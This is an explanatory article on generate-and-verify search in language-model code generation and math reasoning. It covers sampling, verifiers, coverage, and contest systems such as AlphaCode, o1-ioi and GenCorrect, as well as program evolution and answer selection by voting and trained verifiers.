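# Generate-and-verify search in language model code generation and reasoning

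## What does it mean to generate and verify?

Generate-and-verify means solving a problem by producing candidate answers and checking them. In current AI, the candidates usually come from a language model, a neural network that continues text, and the checks come from a test suite, a proof checker or another model. Engineers use this method for programming, mathematics and other work with right and wrong answers, and developers train models on the results of similar checks. Researchers also use the term more loosely for the text a model writes before it answers, and sometimes for the computation inside the network.

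The proposer is the part that produces candidates, and a verifier is anything that judges them. Search is a procedure that produces several candidates, or partial candidates, and uses the verifier's judgements to decide what to keep, drop or try next. Generating one answer and checking it once is therefore not search, and neither is generating a hundred answers without judging them.

### How a language model produces candidates

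A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these methods, notes that drawing one token at a time is mathematically the same as drawing a complete answer from the model's distribution.

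A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting scores to probabilities. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at temperature 2 about 0.67 and 0.33. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Above 0, samples diverge quickly because one unusual early token changes the probabilities of all the later ones. A model asked for the same program ten times may write ten different programs, some using different algorithms.

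In practice, samples can differ even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that one model gave 80 distinct replies when asked 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The replies differed because of rounding. Computers get slightly different sums when they add the same numbers in a different order, and the order depended on how many requests the server was handling together. Once the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 replies were identical. Search systems don't rely on this effect for variety and deliberately set the temperature above 0.

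### Generate-and-test before language models

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, built the idea of generating and verifying into their definition of a problem in the *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They said that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of potential solutions, and that solving it means generating something that passes the test. Someone can have a test without having a good generator. For example, any chess player can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a procedure that produces only winning moves.

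Newell and Simon also saw that part of the test can be built into the generator. To solve AX + B = CX + D, one could try random numbers and substitute each into the equation. Someone who knows algebra would instead subtract CX and B from both sides, then divide by A − C. Each step preserves the solution, so this method never generates a wrong candidate. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure the intelligence involved. This complicates any attempt to find search inside a capable model, because a model that proposes good enough candidates needs little search.

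Program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a description of what they should do, adopted the same scheme. Solar-Lezama's *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018) distinguishes a synthesiser from a compiler by its use of search. A compiler translates by applying fixed rules on a fixed schedule, whereas a synthesiser searches for a program that meets the requirements. The most direct method is enumeration, which builds one program after another until one matches the given examples.

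Enumeration has two problems. First, the number of programs grows exponentially with their length, and many of them are duplicates, since the same long sum can be bracketed in many ways. Second, the examples may not determine which program the user wants. Solar-Lezama points out that an enormous number of functions return 720 when given 6. The user may have wanted the factorial function, but a program that returns 720 for every input also passes.

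Counterexample-guided synthesis addresses the second problem with a more informative verifier, which returns an input on which the proposed program fails. Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers, x and y. The generator proposes "return x", and the verifier returns the counterexample x = 1, y = 2. The generator then proposes "return y", which handles that case but fails on the next counterexample, x = 2, y = 1. "Return 2" would handle both cases, but the verifier can return a third counterexample, x = 3, y = 1. The loop ends when the verifier establishes that a proposed program works for every input, such as one that compares x and y and returns the larger.

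These methods produced small programs, some of them very useful. FlashFill, a feature of Excel since 2013, infers a short text-manipulation program from a few examples that the user types. Language models are a different kind of proposer because they have learned from human code and accept requests in ordinary English. Solar-Lezama gives the example of AlphaCode, which worked from problem descriptions and tests and placed above the 50th percentile in a programming competition.

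### One puzzle in full

Take the numbers 19, 36, 55 and 7. Using each exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, make 65.

Making 65 from 7, 19, 36 and 55, using each number once, is an instance of Countdown, a number game that researchers often use to test reasoning in language models. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives this instance with the answer 55 + 36 − 7 − 19. There are 4! = 24 ways to order the numbers, 4³ = 64 ways to fill the three gaps with operations, and 5 ways to place the brackets, which makes 24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 expressions. Checking the answer takes one line: 55 + 36 = 91, 91 − 7 = 84, 84 − 19 = 65, and each number appears once.

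Sixty of the 7,680 expressions equal 65, so a random guess has a 1 in 128 chance of being correct. All sixty are rearrangements of 55 + 36 − 7 − 19. Some other expressions come close, such as 7 × (36 − 19) − 55, which equals 64.

Organising the search better makes it smaller. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) treats the game as a tree in which each step picks two of the available numbers, combines them with one operation and puts the result back. Each step has 4 possible operations, and the number of possible pairs falls from 6 to 3 to 1, so there are (6 × 4) × (3 × 4) × (1 × 4) = 1,152 paths. The puzzle is the same, but the count is lower because the tree counts sequences of steps and counts each pair once, regardless of order.

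With six numbers, the first formula gives about 31 million expressions, while the check needs only two more operations. *ChainSearch* (2026), which uses the six-number game, notes that the general problem of deciding whether a Countdown instance has a solution is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) describes generation as "provably harder" than checking for many problems, but that is too strong for Countdown.

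### When checking is the hard part

Countdown suits generate-and-verify because finding a solution requires choosing among many combinations, while checking a proposed solution only requires working through one. The same is true of Sudoku and much of programming. In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes a team years to build, though a layperson can quickly see that it works.

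Verifying an answer can take as much work as generating it, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means doing the addition again. Wei gives the example of a new diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. Fact-checking an essay can also take longer than writing it. Chess is somewhat similar, because a program can list the legal moves with very little computation but has to search to work out which ones are good.

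Preparation can make verification easier relative to generation. Answers to a competition math problem are trivial to check once someone has written the answer key, and a good set of tests spares a programmer from reading every line of a candidate program. Someone has to write the answer key or tests first, but can then reuse them for every later candidate.

Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one when there is nothing to search. Davidson and colleagues trained models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. This gap resembles the difference between picking a name from a list and recalling it, and has little to do with combinatorics.

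### Verifiers and their mistakes

Verifiers differ most in what their acceptance guarantees.

| Verifier | What acceptance guarantees | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer match | The final answer equals the one in the key | The reasoning, or the key |
| Tests | The program gave the required output on the tested inputs | Its behaviour on all other inputs |
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement from the accepted axioms | The formal statement may not express what its author meant |
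| Trained scorer | Nothing; the score is an estimate | The answer itself |
| The model itself | Nothing | The answer itself, perhaps through the same error twice |

A trained scorer is a model that has learned from examples to predict correctness. An outcome reward model scores a finished answer, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. The usual way to use a scorer is best-of-N, which samples N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Welleck and colleagues warn that when N is large, this can select an answer that scores highly because of the scorer's errors.

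Self-verification means that the model that proposes an answer also checks it, either while reasoning or in a separate call. The checking prompt in *SkillFactory* (2025) includes an example from the arithmetic game Countdown in which the target is 214 and the proposed answer is (22 − 8) × 38. The expected verdict works through 14 × 38 = 532 and ends in "incorrect". A ten-line program would do the same arithmetic without mistakes, so self-verification is a poor substitute for one in this game. It is more appealing for tasks where nobody can write such a program.

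A false positive is a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct candidate that it rejects. Either can come from a badly written check. If the Countdown checker only computes the total, it will accept 36 + 36 − 7, which is 65 but uses 36 twice and leaves out two numbers. If it compares the answer with the string "55 + 36 − 7 − 19", it will reject the other 59 correct expressions. Models make subtler mistakes when they verify answers. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer when asked for it but still confirmed the old one as well.

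Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how useful a verifier is. If 2% of candidates are correct, a verifier that rejects everything is 98% accurate, even though it accepts none of the correct candidates.

### Coverage

Checking pays off only if a correct candidate turns up. Let p be the probability that one sample is correct on a particular problem. A sample misses with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is correct, known as coverage or pass@k, is therefore

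**coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.**

If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.02, all k = 100 samples fail with probability 0.98^100, or about 0.13. Coverage, the probability that at least one sample is correct, is therefore about 0.87. Reaching 0.95 takes 149 samples. Blind guessing at the Countdown puzzle, where p is 1/128, gives coverage of about 0.54 after 100 guesses.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and putting an average into it gives misleading results. Suppose a model has p = 0.04 on half of a set of problems and p = 0 on the other half. Its average is 0.02, as before, but its coverage with 100 samples is about 0.49. More samples raise the chance of solving problems in the first half, but coverage can never pass 0.5 because the model has no chance of solving the rest.

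Coverage is also useful only if something can recognise the correct candidate. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) sampled 200 solutions to one competition problem from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only one reached the right answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1, so choosing the most common answer would have returned 1. When the same model scored each solution for correctness, it gave the correct one 98% and none of the 124 more than 36%, so the search returned 601. This is a single well-chosen case, but it shows that the verifier can determine whether a search returns the right answer.

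The generation-verification gap measures what gets lost at this stage. It is coverage minus the success rate when the verifier has to choose. If coverage is 0.87 and the chosen answer is right 60% of the time, the gap is 0.27. (Davidson and colleagues use the phrase for something else, the difference between a model's ability to judge answers and its ability to produce them.)

### Four places to look for a search

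"The model searches" can mean four different things, and each calls for its own evidence.

The claim that a model generates and verifies may be about the system around the model. Software that samples a hundred programs, runs tests and returns one that passes is literally searching. Anyone who can read the software's code can check whether it does this, but for a commercial product, outsiders depend on what the company discloses.

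Generate-and-verify may describe how a model was trained. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training software samples answers, checks them automatically and adjusts the network to make successful ones more likely. The evidence for this is the training procedure. Even if training involved search, the finished model may answer correctly on its first attempt, much as a person who knows algebra does.

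A third version concerns the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working. Reasoning models are trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering, and that text can contain what looks like a complete search. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example, in which the goal is to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The search starts with 2 × 5, reaches only 13 and 7, and backtracks, or returns to an earlier point, in this case the start. It then tries 2 × 3, reaches 11 and 1, and backtracks again. Finally, it tries 2 + 3 = 5 and reaches 10 with 5 + 5. The format comes from *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024), whose training data included 500,000 search transcripts from 12 conventional search strategies.

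However, text that looks like generating and verifying is weak evidence that the model is doing either. A model trained on such transcripts might write a dead end because dead ends are common at that point in the text, even if the dead end has no effect on its answer. A more useful test is to change the text, for instance by deleting a check or reversing its verdict, and see whether the model then proceeds differently.

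The last version is about activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to read some property from them, such as whether the current answer is correct. A successful probe shows that the information is present. Testing whether the model uses it requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change or remove the activations and measure the effect on behaviour. Even a positive result would not show that the model is searching. That conclusion would require evidence that the network represents several candidates and that its evaluation of them affects what the model writes.

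None of these claims implies another. Anyone can run a best-of-100 loop around a model without changing the model's activations. In the Countdown example from *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, a block of "latent thinking" replaces the written working, so there is no written search to examine, whether or not the network searches internally. Looser wording makes these claims harder to tell apart. For example, Zhao and colleagues describe o1-Preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, as trained to "perform internal search". "Internal" might refer to the model's chain of thought or to its activations, and evidence of search in the chain of thought would not settle whether the activations also carry out a search.

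## How do code-generation systems choose among the programs they write?

The best records of search run by software outside the model come from programming contests. Contest organisers grade programs on hidden tests and limit or penalise repeated submissions. A model can write thousands of programs for one problem, but its operators may submit only a few, so the software has to choose which ones.

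### AlphaCode's million samples

Many later systems follow the pattern set by DeepMind's AlphaCode. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) sampled up to a million programs per problem from a model trained on public code and past contest problems. To vary the programs, they requested half in Python and half in C++, and added random topic tags and difficulty ratings to the prompt.

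A contest problem usually comes with one or two examples of an input and its correct output. AlphaCode ran every program on these examples and discarded the ones that failed, which removed more than 99% of them. No programs passed on roughly one problem in ten, while thousands passed on many others.

Passing the examples is weak evidence that a program is correct. The paper's Backspace problem gives two strings, s and t, and asks whether someone typing s can end up with t by pressing backspace in place of some letters. The example contains four pairs, such as "ababa" and "ba", with the answers yes, no, no and yes. A program that only checks whether s ends with t gets all four right, but it wrongly answers no for s = "abc" and t = "a". Typing a and b and then pressing backspace instead of c produces "a".

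AlphaCode dealt with this by having a second model write new test inputs. The system didn't have the correct outputs for these inputs, so it could not mark programs right or wrong, but it could group programs that gave the same outputs. On the input "abc" and "a", for example, the programs that check endings would form one group and the correct programs another. AlphaCode then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten. Li and colleagues suggest that this order works because correct programs tend to agree, whereas programs can be wrong in many ways.

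With this method, the largest model solved 21.0% of a set of unseen problems from 1,000 samples each, 26.2% from 10,000, 31.8% from 100,000 and 34.2% from a million. Each tenfold increase in samples added between two and six percentage points. Grouping raised the result for a million samples from 31.8% to 34.2%. In ten simulated contests, AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3%, slightly below the median contestant. Removing the limit of ten submissions moved it to the top 48.8%.

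### OpenAI's pipeline for the 2024 olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for secondary-school students, with six problems worth 100 points each. Every problem has several subtasks, which typically restrict the input so that a simpler or slower program is enough. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask.

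OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its o1 reasoning model with extra training on programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the system, describes the following procedure.

1. The software split each problem into its subtasks and drew 10,000 programs for each subtask. (Elsewhere the paper gives the figure as 10,000 per problem.)
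2. The model wrote programs that produce random test inputs, and also validators, which are programs that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The software kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, and collected 256 inputs per subtask.
3. It ran the candidates on those inputs and put programs with identical outputs into the same cluster.
4. It scored each program using a trained scorer, the program's errors on the model-written inputs and its results on the public examples. A cluster's score was the average over its programs, minus a penalty for every submission already made from that cluster.
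5. It went through the subtasks in turn, hardest first, and submitted the best program from the best cluster.

The software also used the contest's verdicts to make later choices. Once a program had solved an easy subtask, the software had the right outputs for inputs of that kind. It could then reject any candidate for a harder subtask that gave different outputs for those inputs.

o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average. Submitting all 10,000 would have scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. This last figure is coverage measured in points. Selection could therefore have added up to 362.14 − 156 = 206.14 points, and it added 57, or about 28%. The model had written programs worth a gold medal, but the software failed to pick most of the ones that would have made the difference.

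In a separate evaluation on simulated contests from the website Codeforces, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 without selection. A simple filter that rejected programs failing the public examples raised the rating to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. The filter thus accounts for 285 of the 407 points gained, or 70%.

### o3 checks its own programs

After the contest, OpenAI ran a later reasoning model, o3, on the same six problems. This time it sampled only 1,024 programs per problem and did not split the problems into subtasks. It submitted the 50 programs on which o3 had spent the most computation, without considering what the programs contained. o3 scored 395.64, higher than o1-ioi would have scored with 10,000 submissions.

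Some of the checking now took place within each sample, because o3 could write and run code before giving its answer. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second, brute-force program that was too slow for the contest but much simpler, and compared the two programs' outputs. In one published example, its test script generates random strings of one to four letters, runs both programs on them and stops at the first disagreement. This is real verification, since a computer executes both programs, but it would miss a misreading of the problem that both programs share.

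o3 was a stronger model with more recent training data, and both may have contributed to the improvement, so the result doesn't show that selection had become unimportant. OpenAI says the cross-checking emerged from reinforcement learning, but that doesn't establish whether the network itself carries out a search.

### A tournament between clusters

o3's selection rule does not work for every model. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, tried several rules on gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. They drew 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 olympiad and submitted up to 50 per problem.

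| How the system chose its submissions | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs were the most common | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random program representing each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, with the longest-reasoned program representing each cluster | 446.75 |

Choosing the longest reasoning was worse than choosing at random, and AlphaCode's rule of starting with the largest cluster was no better than random. Samadi and colleagues point out that models rarely produce correct programs for problems this hard. If correct programs are rare, the largest clusters are likely to consist of programs that make the same mistake.

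The central part of GenCluster is a tournament. After clustering the programs much as o1-ioi did, GenCluster picks one program to represent each cluster and enters it in ten matches against representatives of other clusters. In each match, a language model compares the two programs and selects the winner. The system ranks clusters by their number of wins and submits programs from the highest-ranked ones. Reasoning length was useful for picking a representative from programs that behaved the same, but it was a poor guide across all programs.

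GenCluster scored 446.75 points, above the 2025 gold threshold of 438.3, but its ranking was imperfect. It placed the best program in one of the top 50 clusters for 35 of the 39 subtasks. Even that measure is generous, because the 50 submissions for a problem have to cover all its subtasks. The judging tournament took about 7.3 billion tokens, roughly as many as writing the programs.

### Feedback between rounds

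GenCluster writes all its candidates before it submits any, so the contest's verdicts can affect which program it submits next but not what the model writes. A system that alternates between writing and submitting can also use the verdicts to guide what it writes. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes such a system, with up to 50 rounds per subtask. In each round, the model writes 40 programs after seeing the earlier submissions and their official verdicts. The system scored 439.28 on the 2025 problems, about a point above the gold threshold.

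NVIDIA researchers then built GenCorrect, which uses fewer rounds (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*). The model writes 200 programs per problem in each of five rounds. The software removes the ones that don't compile and submits ten of the rest, chosen so that their code looks as different as possible. The contest system returns a score for each subtask. The next prompt includes the best score so far on every subtask, several earlier programs, and an instruction to choose one subtask that still has points left.

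This resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, but the contest's feedback contains less information because it shows which subtasks a program failed, not which inputs it failed on. That is still enough to direct the next 200 programs at the unsolved subtasks. The system can also use a program that solves only one subtask as a starting point, whereas a system that chooses once can only collect that program's points.

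On the 2025 problems, the larger of the team's two models averaged 343.9 points after one round and 502.0 after five. Generating 200 programs per problem and submitting all of them would have scored 505. GenCorrect nearly matched that with 50 submissions, although it generated 1,000 programs per problem. The 158-point gain can't be attributed to feedback alone, because the four extra rounds also added 800 programs and 40 submissions, which would have helped anyway.

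Results from another contest fit the idea that detailed feedback helps. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where a submission either passes every test or earns nothing, the same model went from 9.0 to 9.6 solved problems out of 12 in two rounds and then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a pass-or-fail result gives the model less information. But the model also had few problems left to solve, so the comparison is only suggestive.

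The team ran a special version during the 2026 olympiad, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above both the gold threshold of 361.12 and the best human contestant's 498.27. It followed the contestants' rules on time, submissions and internet access, but it ran unofficially and without supervision. It also used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 processors at once, far more computing power than any contestant had.

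Two of the team's choices show what they thought limited the score. First, they compressed the model to run 3.7 times as fast, accepting worse programs in exchange for more of them. In tests on the 2025 problems, compression lowered the score of a single sample from 59.4% to 52.8% of the available points. Second, they expanded the last round to 1,000 programs and chose ten by running every program on 100 model-written inputs and ranking the results with a model-written scoring script.

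The second choice may not have mattered much. In five later runs on the 2026 problems, the standard version of GenCorrect averaged 521.72, and the live score was within the range of those runs, 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest run scored just below the top human.

### Searching over plans

Generating more programs helps less when they all use the same idea. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini write five solution sketches for each of 75 problems and then 25 programs from each sketch. The success rate for a given sketch tended to be close to either 0% or 100%, so writing another program from the same sketch seldom changed the outcome.

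The PlanSearch method creates variety before the model writes any code. The model first writes a few observations about the problem, usually three to six. The software then forms every combination of at most two observations, including the empty combination, so four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 combinations. The model derives new observations from each combination, and the software combines those in the same way. If each combination yields four new observations, this gives 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. For each of these, the model writes a plan, then supposes that the plan is wrong, criticises it and writes another. The model turns each of the resulting 242 plans into a program. In practice, PlanSearch usually produced 300 to 400 programs per problem.

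On LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, 200 programs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave coverage of 55.6% with ordinary sampling and 77.0% with PlanSearch. A single PlanSearch sample was often less likely to be correct than an ordinary one, because PlanSearch spreads its samples over unusual ideas as well as the most likely one. Filtering on the public examples made up for much of this, and PlanSearch then reached 77.1% with 20 submissions.

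PlanSearch tests the finished programs by running them. It doesn't check the plans, and many of its observations may be false. Wang and colleagues use "search" more broadly, to mean any extra computation used to produce an answer.

PlanSearch's gain over ordinary sampling almost disappeared with o1-mini, a reasoning model, where coverage was 91.3% with PlanSearch and 90.8% with ordinary sampling. This may be because o1-mini already considers different approaches in its chain of thought, or because ordinary sampling left few solvable problems unsolved.

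More recent work also finds that much of the difficulty lies in the plan. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one model implement another's plans, with both models' optional reasoning modes switched off. GPT-5.6-Sol solved 66.86% of LiveCodeBench problems when it wrote both the plan and the code. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 71.05% when it wrote the code from GPT-5.6-Sol's plans. The researchers used every plan as generated, without searching over alternatives.

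### Choosing patches for real software

Unlike contest problems, bug reports often don't specify what the program must do or give examples. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that writing complex candidate solutions is no longer difficult for coding agents, and that verifying them reliably has become the harder problem.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks based on issues in real software projects. The model writes a patch, or change to the existing code, and hidden tests check whether it works. The system cannot use those tests to choose between patches. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared other ways to choose. Their 32-billion-parameter model solved 34.4% of tasks with one attempt per task. With 26 attempts per task, it wrote at least one correct patch for 64.4% of tasks.

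One method chose patches by running tests. It used the project's existing tests to catch patches that broke something else, and new tests for the reported bug, written by a second model. This method solved 43.7% of tasks. Another method used a trained scorer, which read the patch along with a record of the model's work, and solved 42.8%. Combining the two solved 51.0%, which left a generation-verification gap of 13.4 points.

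The tests and the scorer worked well together because they failed for different reasons. The tests produced many ties, and on most tasks fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked wrong ones. Many of the new tests didn't reproduce the bug, and a few passed wrong patches while failing correct ones.

The scorer could distinguish between patches with the same test results, but it relied partly on the model's own comments. When Jain and colleagues removed the record of the work and gave it only the patch, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one case where it accepted a wrong patch, its attention was concentrated on passages where the model wrote that the fix worked. The combined method kept only the patches the scorer ranked highly, counted how many tests each passed, and used the scorer to break ties.

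Adding tests improved the result more than adding patches. The result rose from 47.6% to 48.4% with five more patches per task, and to 49.3% with five more runs of the test-writing model instead. *Scoring Verifiers* (2025) also found that the strongest general-purpose models judged solutions better by writing tests than trained scorers did, on most measures and across two sets of short programming problems.

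### The price of running every test

Large test suites are slow to run, so a scorer can be useful even where good tests exist. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between speed and accuracy on short Python programs. On average across their experiments, running a few tests and then using a scorer to rank the programs that passed was 11.64 times as fast as running every test, but accuracy was 8.26% lower in relative terms.

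The researchers sampled 64 programs for each contest problem from a 7-billion-parameter model and measured how often the top-ranked program was correct.

| Method | Correct choice | Programs checked per second |
|---|---|---|
| Every test | 20.69% | 2.95 |
| Scorer alone | 6.34% | 22.53 |
| Ten tests, then scorer | 18.06% | 65.80 |
| Ten tests, then the most common program | 17.12% | 120.93 |

On these problems, the ten tests removed at least 90% of the candidates, which left little for the scorer to do. Adding the scorer improved the result by less than one percentage point over picking the most common surviving program, and it nearly halved the speed.

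The scorer was weak at catching small bugs. In Python, "/" divides and keeps the fraction, while "//" rounds down to a whole number. Two programs that differ only in this operator are hard for a scorer to distinguish, but one test can show which is wrong. Orlanski and colleagues expect scorers to be more useful when even a single test is slow, for example because the software must first set up a whole project, but they did not test that case.

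A scorer can also save time by deciding which candidates to check first, without making the final decision, as in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026). Its scores then need not be accurate probabilities, as long as higher-scoring programs are more likely to be correct. Accuracy matters more when a system relies on the scores themselves, and *SWE-RM* (2025) argues that success at picking the best of several patches is not a sufficient measure of a scorer's quality.

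### Evolving programs against a score

Some problems have no pass mark. A program that packs circles into a shape might be improved to pack them more tightly, and a fast program might be made faster. For such problems, the evaluator returns a score, and a system can use the highest-scoring programs so far as starting points for new ones.

FunSearch, described in *Nature* in 2024, applied this idea to mathematics. It used a language model to evolve small scoring functions for problems such as packing items into bins and constructing cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, evolves programs more generally. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a loop that keeps a population of programs and has a language model alter some of the better ones.

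In each cycle, AlphaEvolve picks a parent program that has scored well, asks the model for edits, runs the edited program in isolation and records its score. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores go back into the database. The system could get stuck improving one idea if it always picked the best program as parent, so it divides the population into groups, called islands, and keeps some programs for their variety as well as their score.

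GenCorrect also shows the model its earlier programs, but it stops after five rounds and has a known maximum score. AlphaEvolve can continue for as long as its users are willing to pay, because any measurable improvement can become the next parent. This makes the scoring function especially important, since the search may not preserve something the user cares about if the score leaves it out. The user supplies a description of the problem, a first program and an evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

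Several newer systems change the loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version of the loop that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) evolves the parts of a game-playing program separately, with one process improving the general search method across all games and others improving the knowledge needed for each game. When a single process evolved all the parts, the programs adapted too closely to particular games. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) replaces single requests for edits with persistent agents that design and run experiments.

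It is less clear how much the evolutionary machinery contributes. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a system with no population or islands. A short Python script keeps the current best program, makes one call to a language model per round and checks the result. The system broke ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings, at a cost of $28.

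An evolutionary system's prompts include earlier programs and their scores, so they use more tokens than prompts with only the problem. This makes fair comparison difficult, because if two systems each write 1,000 programs, the evolutionary one may have used many more tokens. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) proposes in its title to compare by tokens instead, and *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) takes the same approach. An evolutionary system then has to outperform independent sampling, which can produce more programs with the same number of tokens.

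## How are answers chosen when no program can check them?

Running candidate programs gives some evidence for choosing among them, even when nobody knows the correct output. The answer to a math word problem is usually just a number preceded by written reasoning, with no program to run. After sampling many such answers, a system can choose one by counting how often each appears, having a model judge the reasoning, or both.

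### Three rules, three different answers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) asked several models how much Jeff gets if he and Brad divide 100 dollars and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The correct answer is 80, and the models' wrong answers included 100 and 400.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions, and a trained scorer rates each one between 0 and 1. (The counts and scores below are hypothetical.)

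| Final answer | Solutions | Scores | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 80 | 3 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

- Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, ignores the scores and returns the most common answer, 100.
- Best-of-N returns the answer of the solution with the highest score, 400.
- A weighted vote adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and returns the answer with the highest total, 80.

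The weighted vote does best here, but each rule can fail in its own way. Majority vote fails whenever the model's most likely answer is wrong, and drawing more samples doesn't help. On problems from AIME, an American high-school math competition, Zhao and colleagues found that a vote over 10,000 samples was no more accurate than a vote over 50.

Best-of-N fails if even one wrong solution scores higher than all the correct ones. This happened with the real version of the problem above, where Cobbe and colleagues' smaller verifier gave its highest score to a solution with the wrong answer, 400.

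A weighted vote fails when many low scores for the same wrong answer add up to more than the correct answer's total. In Zhao and colleagues' competition problem, the one correct solution scored 0.98, while 124 solutions shared a wrong answer. If those 124 had averaged a score of 0.01, their total of 1.24 would have won the vote.

### Trained verifiers for mathematics

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced trained verifiers for math problems, although another group developed a similar method at the same time. Cobbe's group collected 8,500 grade-school word problems, a dataset called GSM8K, and trained a verifier in three steps.

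1. They trained a generator, a version of GPT-3, on the problems and their written solutions.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and software labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct.
3. They trained a second model on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

For a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score. Researchers now call this kind of verifier an outcome reward model, because its training labels depend only on whether the final answer is correct. A solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning is therefore labeled correct.

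With a verifier choosing among its answers, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. Cobbe and colleagues compare the benefit to making the model 30 times as large.

The researchers trained the generator for only two passes through the data. More passes kept improving its single best guess, but its coverage over 100 samples soon began to fall because the solutions became too similar.

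Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on coarse clues rather than checking the reasoning thoroughly.

Accuracy rose as the number of candidate solutions increased to 400 and then declined, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier ranks highly. Taking a vote among the top-ranked solutions gave better results than returning only the highest-ranked one. Voting worked best among the top three to five solutions when there were 100 samples, and among about the top 30 when there were 3,200.

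### Scoring unfinished solutions

Best-of-N uses as much computation to finish a solution with a mistake in its first line as to finish a good one. With a process reward model, the software can abandon a bad solution early. In the problem about Jeff and Brad, the model should give a high score to "Brad gets x and Jeff gets 4x" and a low score to "so 4x = 100".
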